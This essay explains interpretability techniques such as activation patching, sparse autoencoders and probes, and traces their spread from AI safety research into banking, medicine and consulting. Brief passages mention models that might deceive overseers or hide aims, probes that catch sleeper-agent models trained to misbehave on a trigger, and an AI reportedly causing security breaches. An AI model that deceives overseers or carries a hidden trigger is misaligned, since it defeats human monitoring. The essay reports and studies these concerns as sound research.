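# How Interpretability Methods from AI Safety Spread into Finance, Medicine and Law

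## What the methods do and why they were built

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine and alter a neural network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a short history of the field, traces the name to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image-recognition networks. From 2021 the work moved to language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. A community grew up around it, and many of its members feared that advanced AI could one day threaten humanity. They developed or popularised a small set of techniques for finding which parts of a model produce a given behaviour and what those parts represent. Banks, medical researchers and legal scholars now use the same techniques for their own purposes.

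A neural network is unusually easy to experiment on. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that a researcher can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. Anyone with a copy of the model can therefore usually get the data they need, but the data is hard to interpret because it consists of millions of unlabeled numbers.

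### Activations, attention heads and logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to its values. An activation is the number or numbers that one part of the network produces while processing an input. It can be as small as the single number from one neuron or as large as the whole running list at one token, which is called the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers use as a standard test case, the residual stream is 768 numbers long. Activations change with each input, while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same.

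Much of the arithmetic in a layer handles one token at a time, so it can't connect a John at the end of a sentence with the John at the start. Attention heads make that connection. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, combines information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The head computes where to get information separately from what information to move, so an experimenter can alter one and leave the other alone. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in total.

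At the end of the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often work with the logit difference, which is the score for one answer minus the score for another. The exponential of this difference gives the odds between the two answers. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, gives GPT-2 Small a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The logit is 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John". The difference of 2.74 means odds of about 15 to 1, which matches the probabilities of 70 per cent for Mary and 4.5 per cent for John.

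### Activation patching, step by step

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies the indirect object task, chosen because it uses real language but is simple enough to analyse. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task, reports an accuracy of only about 80 per cent for the model, presumably because it requires the right name to rank above every other word, not just the wrong name.

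A high score shows that the model can do the task but gives no hint of where in the network the work happens. Activation patching addresses that by copying an activation from one run of the model into another run to see how much the output changes. It needs a pair of near-identical prompts that should give different answers, and it takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out as follows (the prompts here come from the TransformerLens tutorial):

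1. In the clean run, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and the researcher stores its activations. The right answer is Mary.
2. In the corrupted run, the second "John" becomes "Mary", which makes John the right answer. The researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single head, with the value from the clean run. The rest of the network then computes as usual.

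The measure throughout is the logit for Mary minus the logit for John, written LD below. To make results comparable across prompts and models, researchers rescale it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer, and a negative score means it pushed the model further towards the wrong name. In the TransformerLens tutorial, the clean difference, averaged over eight prompts, is 3.55 and the corrupted one is −3.55. If patching a head raised the difference from −3.55 to zero, so that the model favoured neither name, the score would be 3.55 divided by 7.10, or one half.

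The researcher then repeats the third run for every part of interest. Patching the residual stream layer by layer and token by token shows that all the relevant information sits at the second name until about layer 7, then moves to the last word of the prompt over layers 7 and 8. The start and end points follow from the setup, because the prompts differ only in the second name and the model produces its answer at the last word. The experiment's new finding is that the information moves abruptly, without stopping at the words in between. Patching the 144 heads one at a time narrows the search to about ten that strongly affect the answer.

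The pair of prompts is one of two choices that determine what such an experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from the same sentence in Italian locates the parts of the model that track language, while patching from a sentence about the Louvre locates the parts that look up the landmark. The experiment cannot detect anything the two prompts share, so the John and Mary pair cannot show how the model recognises that these are names.

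Researchers also choose the direction of the copy. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose that two heads each supply the right answer independently. Breaking either one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the answer, so a researcher who runs only this test will conclude that neither head matters. Restoring either one brings the answer back. If the two heads must work together, breaking either one removes the answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back. Zhang and Nanda also found that different ways of corrupting the prompt can pick out different heads, an early sign of reliability problems that later studies have explored at length. Other names for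 this operation include causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

### Attribution patching

Patching is slow, because each part needs its own run. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions that a thorough researcher would have to patch one by one. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a shortcut that he began working on at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. It uses the gradient, the same quantity that drives the training of networks, which states how fast the output would change if an activation moved by a tiny amount. Multiply that rate by the distance the activation would travel in a real patch, and the product is an estimate of the patch's effect:

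$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a\,=\,a_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here *a* is the activation and *m* is the measure, such as the logit difference. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to estimate the effect of every patch in the model at once. Nanda calculates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model.

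The method estimates the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. It assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, but networks are nonlinear. Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which it can miss important parts of a network. The activation may start where the output curve is flat, so that the gradient is close to zero even though the full patch would have a large effect. Or a part may affect the output by two routes that nearly cancel, so that a small error in estimating one route can outweigh the net effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) supports the method, but its estimates track the real patching effects only weakly (an R² of 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement) and are about twice as large as they should be. Most of the error may come from a few components. In the GPT-2 tests of *Correcting Attribution Patching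 with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components account for 80 per cent of it.

Nanda offered the method only as a way to generate hypotheses. Kramár and colleagues likewise use it as a filter, ranking the parts by estimated effect and then patching the top-ranked ones to measure their actual effects. A study that stops at the ranking has not tested its estimates.

### The indirect object circuit and its three tests

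Wang and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted to find a whole circuit and explain how its parts fit together. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that together carry out one task. They worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a refinement in which the patch affects only one chosen later part and leaves everything else unchanged. The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven classes and uses 1.1 per cent of the possible pairs of a head and a token position.

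The main part of the circuit works much as a person might have designed it. Duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first and signal that the name has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it shifts the name mover heads' attention away from John. The name movers attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output.

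The other four classes are less tidy. Two of them, the previous token heads and the induction heads, detect the repeated name by a second route. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate that this helps the model hedge its predictions. The team was surprised to find backup name movers. When it disabled all the regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads, which had been doing something else, took over.

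The backups show why it is hard to know whether any circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues addressed this with three numerical tests. All three involve knocking out heads, which means replacing a head's activation with its average over sentences that have the same grammar but three unrelated names. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is the average logit difference of the circuit alone, with every head outside it knocked out.

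A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the full model, meaning that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Here the gap was 0.46 and the model's score was 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87 per cent of the model's performance.

A complete circuit contains everything the model uses. Removing any set of heads K from both the circuit and the model should then reduce their performance equally, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K inside the circuit. A circuit that missed a backup system would fail this test, since the full model would still work after a knockout that disabled the circuit. There are too many sets to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but the circuit failed because a search for the worst case found sets with gaps as large as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

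Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute. For each head *v*, there must be some set K such that knocking out *v* in addition to K makes a large difference, measured by |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|. Every head passed, though for some the difference was as little as 1 per cent of the original score.

Wang and colleagues also built a cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the careful circuit's 0.46, so anyone who checked faithfulness alone would have preferred the worse explanation. Knocking out random sets of heads quickly exposed the cruder circuit, although the two did about equally badly under the worst-case search. The careful circuit, the best known in the field, therefore passes two of the team's own tests but fails the hardest version of the third, on a task simple enough to explain in one sentence. Wang and colleagues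 reported this failure themselves, and it is a useful benchmark for circuits that other people claim to have found in larger models.

The team also tried to confuse the model using what they had learned. If it works by spotting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when a passage repeats both names. Adding a sentence in which Mary has a good day raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23 per cent, while the rate was 0.4 per cent when the added sentence was about John instead. The team conceded that someone could have found this weakness without identifying the circuit.

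### Sparse autoencoders

The indirect object circuit describes what attention heads do, and heads are easy to count. Identifying what a network represents is harder because its smallest units, neurons, do not correspond to single ideas. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition. A layer with 512 neurons can represent many more than 512 concepts if each concept has its own direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, and only a few concepts are present at a time.

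If that is right, the thing to look for is the directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns them by rewriting the model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned set. The model itself stays frozen. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use about the simplest version there is. An encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for each feature, and a decoder adds the features back together in those strengths to rebuild the activation:

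$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_j c_j f_j$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, each row of the matrix *M* is one feature direction *f*, and *b* is a learned offset. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of the active features and so penalises using many of them. The constant α controls the trade-off between the two, and raising it makes the description of each activation shorter and less accurate. Newer SAEs, such as those in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), usually learn separate matrices for the encoder and the decoder. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at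 OpenAI set the number of active features directly, which removes the need to tune α.

The user also chooses how many features an SAE has, so the method does not determine how many concepts a layer contains. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from one 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on a run with 4,096.

A feature comes out of training as a numbered direction with no name. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to name one, by looking at the inputs that activate it most or by altering it and watching how the output changes. Because there are thousands of features, researchers often use another language model to name them. Cunningham and colleagues had a model write a description of each feature and then predict, from the description alone, where the feature would be active. They scored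 each description by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Of the first five features in one layer, "the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than chance. On average, the features still scored well above neurons and other decompositions in the early layers, but most of that advantage was gone by the last layer.

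The loss doesn't reward a feature for matching a human concept or depend on whether the model uses the feature, so researchers have to show both after training. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage because a feature's effect on the output, which training ignores, can serve as an independent check.

### Steering and probes

Steering means raising or lowering an internal feature to change what the model outputs. The arithmetic is short. To move a set of features F from their current strengths *c* to new strengths *c̄*, the researcher adds the difference along each feature's direction and lets the model carry on from there:

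$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, f_j$$

If the new strengths come from a run on another prompt, this is activation patching with features in place of heads, which Cunningham and colleagues used on the indirect object task. If the researcher picks the strengths, it is steering. One feature that Cunningham and colleagues found is active on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the logit for a following "s", as expected of a feature that helps the model write "let's". Steering doesn't require an SAE, since it can use any direction, and other researchers have steered with directions found by simpler methods.

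A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each input (for example, as having a singular or plural subject), trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. Probing takes the fewest resources of the methods described here, but it also shows the least. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues stress in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). It can also be hard to tell whether the model had already encoded the information or the probe learned it during training. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, in badly designed studies, probes appeared to extract more from random numbers than from a trained network.

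### What safety researchers wanted

Testing a model by its answers can miss hidden aims and knowledge. A model with a hidden aim could behave exactly like one without it throughout the test, and a model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still contain that information. Someone who could read the model's internal states would not have to trust its outputs.

In their introduction, Cunningham and colleagues cite the risk that future AIs "might deceive humans in order to accomplish undesirable goals" as one motivation for the work. Bricken and colleagues write that a good set of features would make it possible to monitor a network for particular features, including safety-relevant ones, to change its behaviour predictably, and to show that it is using a given property of the data when it produces a given output. Wang and colleagues also hope to predict how a model will act in situations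 unlike those in its training.

These purposes require thorough explanations. An overseer worried about deception needs to know that the list of parts is complete, because a missing part may be the one that matters. This is presumably why a safety group would look for knockouts that break its own circuit. Most of the evidence, however, came from models that nobody feared, such as GPT-2 Small, which does not form plans. The researchers were developing their methods on easy cases because they expected to need them for harder ones.

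### How much of this came from safety research

Activation patching did not originate in AI safety, although these methods are commonly described as products of that field. Vig and colleagues, who worked at Salesforce, Harvard and the Technion, published the essential operation in 2020 in a study of gender bias, two years before the indirect object circuit was published. They took it from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics with roots in the early 1990s. In their textbook example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. The drug therefore affects their health both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin.

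In their study, a neuron takes the place of the aspirin. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1 per cent to "he" and 22.4 per cent to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, Vig and colleagues kept the word "nurse", set that neuron to the value it would have had for "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. This procedure is effectively a patch, though they did not call it one. In a related test with attention heads, they found that changing 10 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. They also saw that networks suit this kind of work because a researcher can run the same sentence again with one thing changed, whereas a doctor can never learn how the same patient would have fared on a different drug.

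Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the first use of the technique on neural networks to Vig and colleagues and to a 2020 paper by Geiger and colleagues. They note that Nanda's popular guide had credited a paper from 2022. Vig and colleagues cite an earlier study, from 2018, in which Giulianelli and colleagues altered a language model's internal states to see how this affected subject-verb agreement.

The other methods have similar origins. Language researchers were training probes by 2016. Steering grew out of the discovery, in the early 2010s, that people could do arithmetic with the lists of numbers that represent words. Researchers were using sparse autoencoders to find edges in images by 2011, according to the historical primer in *Position* (2025), and Cunningham and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to a 1997 paper on sparse coding. Attribution patching perhaps has the strongest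 claim to have originated in a safety-minded laboratory, but Kramár and colleagues list work from 2016 and 2017 that had suggested the same kind of approximation.

The safety community still contributed a lot. It combined these pieces into a programme of taking whole behaviours apart, set explicit tests for the result, made SAEs work on language models at scale, and wrote the free software and tutorials that newcomers learn from. "Safety-popularised" would be a fairer label than "safety-originated". The distinction matters when judging uses outside the field, because a lender that patches a credit model to look for bias has a purpose closer to that of Vig and colleagues than a search for deceptive AI does.

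The confusion over origins has a social explanation. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, academics who study language had been examining the insides of language models for years, and had their own workshop from 2018. The newcomers often came from outside the discipline, drawn by arguments about existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some argued against publishing for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. Neither group read much of the other's work, and when they met, the academics complained that their own tools were being reinvented. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, both groups were motivated by scientific curiosity and social responsibility, while the concern with catastrophe belonged mainly to the newcomers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) cite this account in *Unboxing the Black Box*, but oversimplify it by saying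 that the two communities share one goal, AI safety.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Because of the same history, the word "mechanistic" has four senses, which Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it uncovers causal mechanisms inside the network that explain how inputs become outputs. In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals qualifies, whether or not it establishes a cause. In the narrow cultural sense, research is mechanistic if it comes from the community that grew out of the AI safety movement. In the broad cultural sense, the term covers all research on interpreting AI, especially language models, because established academics have also adopted the fashionable term, partly for funding and career reasons.

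The four senses of "mechanistic" classify some real work differently. The gender bias study is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense but not in the narrow cultural one. An SAE whose features nobody has tested by intervention meets the broad technical sense but not the narrow one, even if central members of the community built it. In his guide, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but left out the 2022 paper he credited with the technique. A few researchers want a stricter standard than any of the four, requiring a complete causal path from input to output, which would disqualify most of the field's early successes.

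For readers of papers from banks or hospitals, the difference between the two technical senses of "mechanistic" matters most. A team that trains a probe on a diagnostic model and calls the result mechanistic is using the word in an accepted sense, but it has not yet shown that the model's diagnosis depends on what the probe found.

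## How the methods reach other industries

Bank and hospital teams can get these methods from several existing sources. Safety researchers have put courses, code and trained SAEs online for free, companies sell their expertise, consultants recommend the methods, and newcomers learn from one another's papers. Readers can often tell from a published study which route a team took, because the study repeats a sequence of steps or a mistake particular to that route.

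### A safety course and a code library

The clearest case comes from Discover Financial Services, an American credit card company. In *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small responds to customer complaints that might point to illegal discrimination in lending. They say they adapted the steps for the indirect object task from ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) to compliance work. ARENA is a course that trains engineers for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Anyone can read the course materials, by Callum McDougall, online. For code, Golgoon and colleagues point to TransformerLens, a free library that Neel Nanda created.

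The Discover team borrowed specific techniques as well as the general idea. Like Wang and colleagues, who filled templates with names, places and objects to make test sentences, the team fills templates with financial products, overdue balances and protected groups. It measures the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" instead of "Mary" and "John", and its corrupted prompts replace a woman with a man. The team then patches the residual stream, whole layers, single heads and finally the separate parts of each head. Several of the diagrams also come from the course, with McDougall's permission.

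Some of the methods did not carry over. Golgoon and colleagues describe the three tests of a circuit (faithfulness, completeness and minimality) but report results for none of them, and they leave path patching to future work. They also credit activation patching to a 2022 paper, the same mistake as in Nanda's guide, perhaps because people who learn a field from its teaching materials tend to learn its history from them too.

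The sociologist Joan Fujimura described this kind of transfer in *Crafting Science* (1992). She argued that many laboratories took up research on cancer genes in the 1980s because of a "standardized package", a theory joined to a standard set of techniques. The theory held that cancer begins when certain normal genes go wrong. The techniques were those of recombinant DNA, which biologists could by then learn from manuals and carry out with bought materials. Together, the theory and techniques reduced a broad question to a problem that an ordinary laboratory could finish.

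ARENA and TransformerLens fit this description well. The theory is that networks contain circuits that carry out recognisable tasks, the technique is patching, and the worked example is the John and Mary sentences. A small research group at a card company could therefore produce a result about fair lending without devising its own procedure. In Fujimura's account, a shared package also lets many laboratories build on each other's results, which makes the findings sturdier, but finance shows little sign of this so far. A team at Barclays, the British bank, published a similar paper ten months later without citing Discover's, and said that its own work was the first in finance as far as it knew.

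### Features that anyone can search

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) of Barclays also used SAEs, but they did not have to train any because Google DeepMind had already released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia lets visitors search such collections by keyword. Tatsat and Shater searched for "credit risk related" and found features with labels such as "financial terms related to banking and credit risk". They also ran one of their steering experiments on the site.

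Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in 2023. Its supporters include Anthropic and two funders of work on AI risk, Open Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) says the site is meant to help people understand AI models soon enough to align the powerful ones, but he also invites applied projects unrelated to safety. The site grew from 11 models in March 2025 to 40 by late 2026, when it had more than 50 million searchable features and other directions. Its listings include Qwen Scope, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and an SAE for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic distributes free circuit-tracing tools through the site and says it looks forward to seeing what other people do with them.

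The availability of free models also influences which ones outsiders study. These methods need access to a model's internals, so a bank can apply them to GPT-2 or Gemma but not to a commercial model it reaches over the internet. Golgoon and colleagues say they could not practically examine BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on financial text, because it is not open source. They chose GPT-2 Small for simplicity. The published results from finance therefore concern models whose internals are easy to access, which may not be the ones banks rely on.

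In a 1989 paper about a zoology museum in Berkeley, the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer asked how people with different aims can work together. Amateur collectors, trappers, university administrators and professional zoologists wanted different things from the museum, but they all worked with the same specimens, field notes and maps. Star and Griesemer called such things "boundary objects". Each group can use a boundary object in its own way, but all the groups recognise it well enough to cooperate without first agreeing on a purpose.

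An SAE feature is suited to this. Feature 471 in one of the Gemma SAEs, which Tatsat and Shater identify with credit risk, is the same direction in the same model for everyone who loads it. A safety researcher could use it to test a monitoring method while a bank analyst uses it to read company news. But Star and Griesemer were explaining cooperation, and there is hardly any in the Barclays case. The museum's staff gave collectors instructions and received specimens in return, whereas Tatsat and Shater took features from a website and apparently sent nothing back. They also seem to have known the tools much better than the people behind them. They describe Neuronpedia as a project that DeepMind initiated, and their reference list has an entry under the name of Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, with the web address of Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Hinton did not write.

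### A company that sells interpretability

Goodfire, a public benefit corporation in San Francisco, sells help to organisations that want more than a website can give. On its early website, it described its mission as solving "the technical alignment problem for powerful AI systems". Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded the company in June 2024, according to Contrary Research, which is run by a venture capital firm. Ho and Balsam had left a recruitment start-up because they had come to believe AI risk was the most important thing to work on, and McGrath had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team. Six months before founding Goodfire, Ho had argued on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, that for-profit companies could grow faster than charities and bring new resources into safety work.

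Goodfire raised 7 million dollars from investors in August 2024. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports that it raised another 50 million in April 2025. Anthropic invested in the second round, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million in funding, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The valuation may have risen considerably since then. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) links OpenAI's interest in the acquisition to the summer of 2026, when its staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches.

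Goodfire's first product, Ember, gave customers access to the features of Llama models for a fee based on how much text they processed. Contrary Research names the Japanese technology company Rakuten and two AI safety firms, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, as early partners. The sample uses it describes include classifying financial news with a decision tree based on which features are active, and looking up outside documents when a chosen feature crosses a threshold. Tatsat and Shater tried versions of both ideas at Barclays, but they don't cite Goodfire, so it is hard to know whether one influenced the other.

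Goodfire now divides its business in two. One part helps customers control what their models learn and how they behave. The other, which includes its life sciences work, extracts knowledge that models have learned from data but people don't yet have. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire offers to check whether a model's predictions rest on real biology or on quirks of the dataset, to look for new biomarkers inside the model, and to build models that customers can correct feature by feature. The page presents work with the Mayo Clinic on disease-causing genetic variants, with the company Prima Mente on detecting Alzheimer's disease from blood samples, and with the Arc Institute, a research non-profit, on a model trained on DNA. The Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology, which Goodfire discloses in its announcement of their partnership.

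The Arc Institute project resembles Star and Griesemer's museum much more than the Barclays paper does. Biologists and Goodfire's interpretability researchers worked together on the same features, the biologists to learn about genomes and the researchers to learn about models.

Goodfire still works on AI safety alongside biotechnology. In its February 2026 announcement, it calls alignment "nonnegotiable" and argues that work on real models provides useful feedback. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. But biotechnology firms now pay for Goodfire's work too, and a biomarker that holds up in new patients is worth the money to them even if the method that found it would never catch a deceptive AI.

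### Advice from a consultancy

Executives are more likely to hear about interpretability from their consultants. Deloitte's *Looking inside the LLM* (2025), a short report for companies in regulated industries, profiles one AI developer, Anthropic. It quotes an Anthropic manager and lists an Anthropic employee among its contacts. It argues that banks and hospitals must show that their models work as intended, that they can't do this properly for models they did not build and cannot examine, and that interpretability will therefore become a practical necessity. It gives readers a choice between aligning with AI providers that prioritise interpretability research and becoming dependent on providers that don't. This reads a lot like a sales pitch, because Anthropic is the only example of the first kind.

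Research results can change when they are summarised for business readers. Deloitte reports that Anthropic's "defection probes" identify problematic behaviour before it occurs with over 99 per cent accuracy. The figure comes from a 2024 post by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which tested the probes on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The 99 per cent is an AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. It is not the share of correct verdicts, and a nearly perfect ranking can still produce many false alarms if real misbehaviour is rare. The post also warned that the probes might not work on a model that had become deceptive without being deliberately trained to.

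Deloitte's report gives the number without the explanation, apart from the post's title in an endnote. Deloitte does describe Anthropic's methods as proofs of concept and acknowledges that they have limits, so a careful reader would not conclude that they are ready for a bank to install.

### How a finance paper became an authority on patching

The methods also spread through papers, sometimes by an unusual route. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (Bahador, 2025), a study from the Krembil Research Institute in Toronto, further trained GPT-2 on 9,958 abstracts, mostly about epilepsy, and used activation patching to find where the model stores medical knowledge. It cites the Discover paper three times: for mechanistic interpretability in general, for the pairing of clean and corrupted prompts, and for direct logit attribution, which measures how much each part of a network adds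 to the final scores.

None of these ideas started at Discover. The references lead from an epilepsy study to the credit card company's paper, then to a course for safety engineers, and finally to the indirect object paper. A paper written to introduce a method to one industry can therefore become a reference for the method itself in another, though one example can't show how common this is.

The study's arithmetic has problems that more exposure to the original work might have prevented. In one experiment, the logit difference was 0.76 in the clean run, −0.34 in the corrupted run and 0.43 after patching the first feedforward layer. In another, the three values were 0.1261, −1.4626 and −0.0899. The standard patching score gives

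$$\frac{0.43 - (-0.34)}{0.76 - (-0.34)} = 0.70 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{-0.0899 - (-1.4626)}{0.1261 - (-1.4626)} = 0.86$$

Bahador writes out the first formula but reports a recovery of 56 per cent. For the second experiment, the paper reports 13.6 per cent, which is the share that the patch failed to recover, and concludes that the layer contributes little. The patch actually recovered 86.4 per cent, which suggests that the layer contributes a lot.

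A third experiment patched the final output layer and recovered 100 per cent, which Bahador takes as evidence that the model stores definitions there. But that layer outputs the logits from which the score is calculated, so copying its output from the clean run would restore the clean result for any question. The Discover paper describes the score correctly, so these errors are new. They show that someone can cite the method, run the code and get a plausible number without noticing that the experiment could have had only one result.

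### Do users trust the methods more than their makers do?

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance systems, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes the most confident people as those committed to the programme but not involved in producing the knowledge behind it. The engineers closest to the measurements were well aware of what could be wrong with them, and opponents of the missiles and supporters of rival weapons also had doubts. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty between these two groups the "certainty trough". If it applies to interpretability, analysts and consultants should sound surer than the people who build the tools.

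Tatsat and Shater open by calling mechanistic interpretability "the most intuitive and transparent way to understand LLM behavior". Two months earlier, Lin, whose website they used, had written that interpretability is an unsolved problem and that anyone who denies this is selling something, misinformed or both. In December 2025 the Google DeepMind interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and Callum McDougall were among the paper's eight authors. Nanda and McDougall had created the library and the course on which the Discover paper relies, so they had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering while people outside the field were still taking up its early methods.

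Some users, however, had clearly read about the methods' weaknesses, even if their headline claims don't always reflect them. Golgoon and colleagues call their work a first step. Tatsat and Shater concede, near the end of their paper, that many of the techniques fail to generalise to real financial applications. Bahador repeats warnings from Nanda and other developers of these methods that patching can give false positives and that attribution patching can give false negatives.

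The people who develop these methods also disagree with each other. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes an argument that broke out in October 2026. Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the apparent tangle inside neural networks. For example, he now thinks a neuron in an old image-recognition model responded to both cars and cats because both contain a V shape. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical safety work, countered that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the best models. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the post was little more than a hunch. All three are specialists, so unfamiliarity with the research can't explain their disagreement.

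Having something to sell may explain as much as distance does. Anthropic is a toolmaker that helped invent the probes in the Deloitte report, yet the report presents Anthropic's results in their most flattering form. Published statements are also a poor guide to what people privately believe. A proper test would put the same questions about reliability to toolmakers and to users in banks and hospitals, but nobody seems to have done this.

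### Demonstrations and deployed use

It is unclear how far these methods have spread, because there appears to be no survey of how many banks, hospitals or law firms use them and no count of the papers that apply them outside AI research. Broader figures help little. Contrary Research expected the market for "explainable AI" to reach about 10 billion dollars in 2025, but that label covers every technique for explaining a model's output, and most of them do not involve examining the model's internals. Contrary Research also reports that the amount of text processed through Ember was nearly tripling each month in 2025, but attributes the growth to hundreds of researchers doing basic interpretability work.

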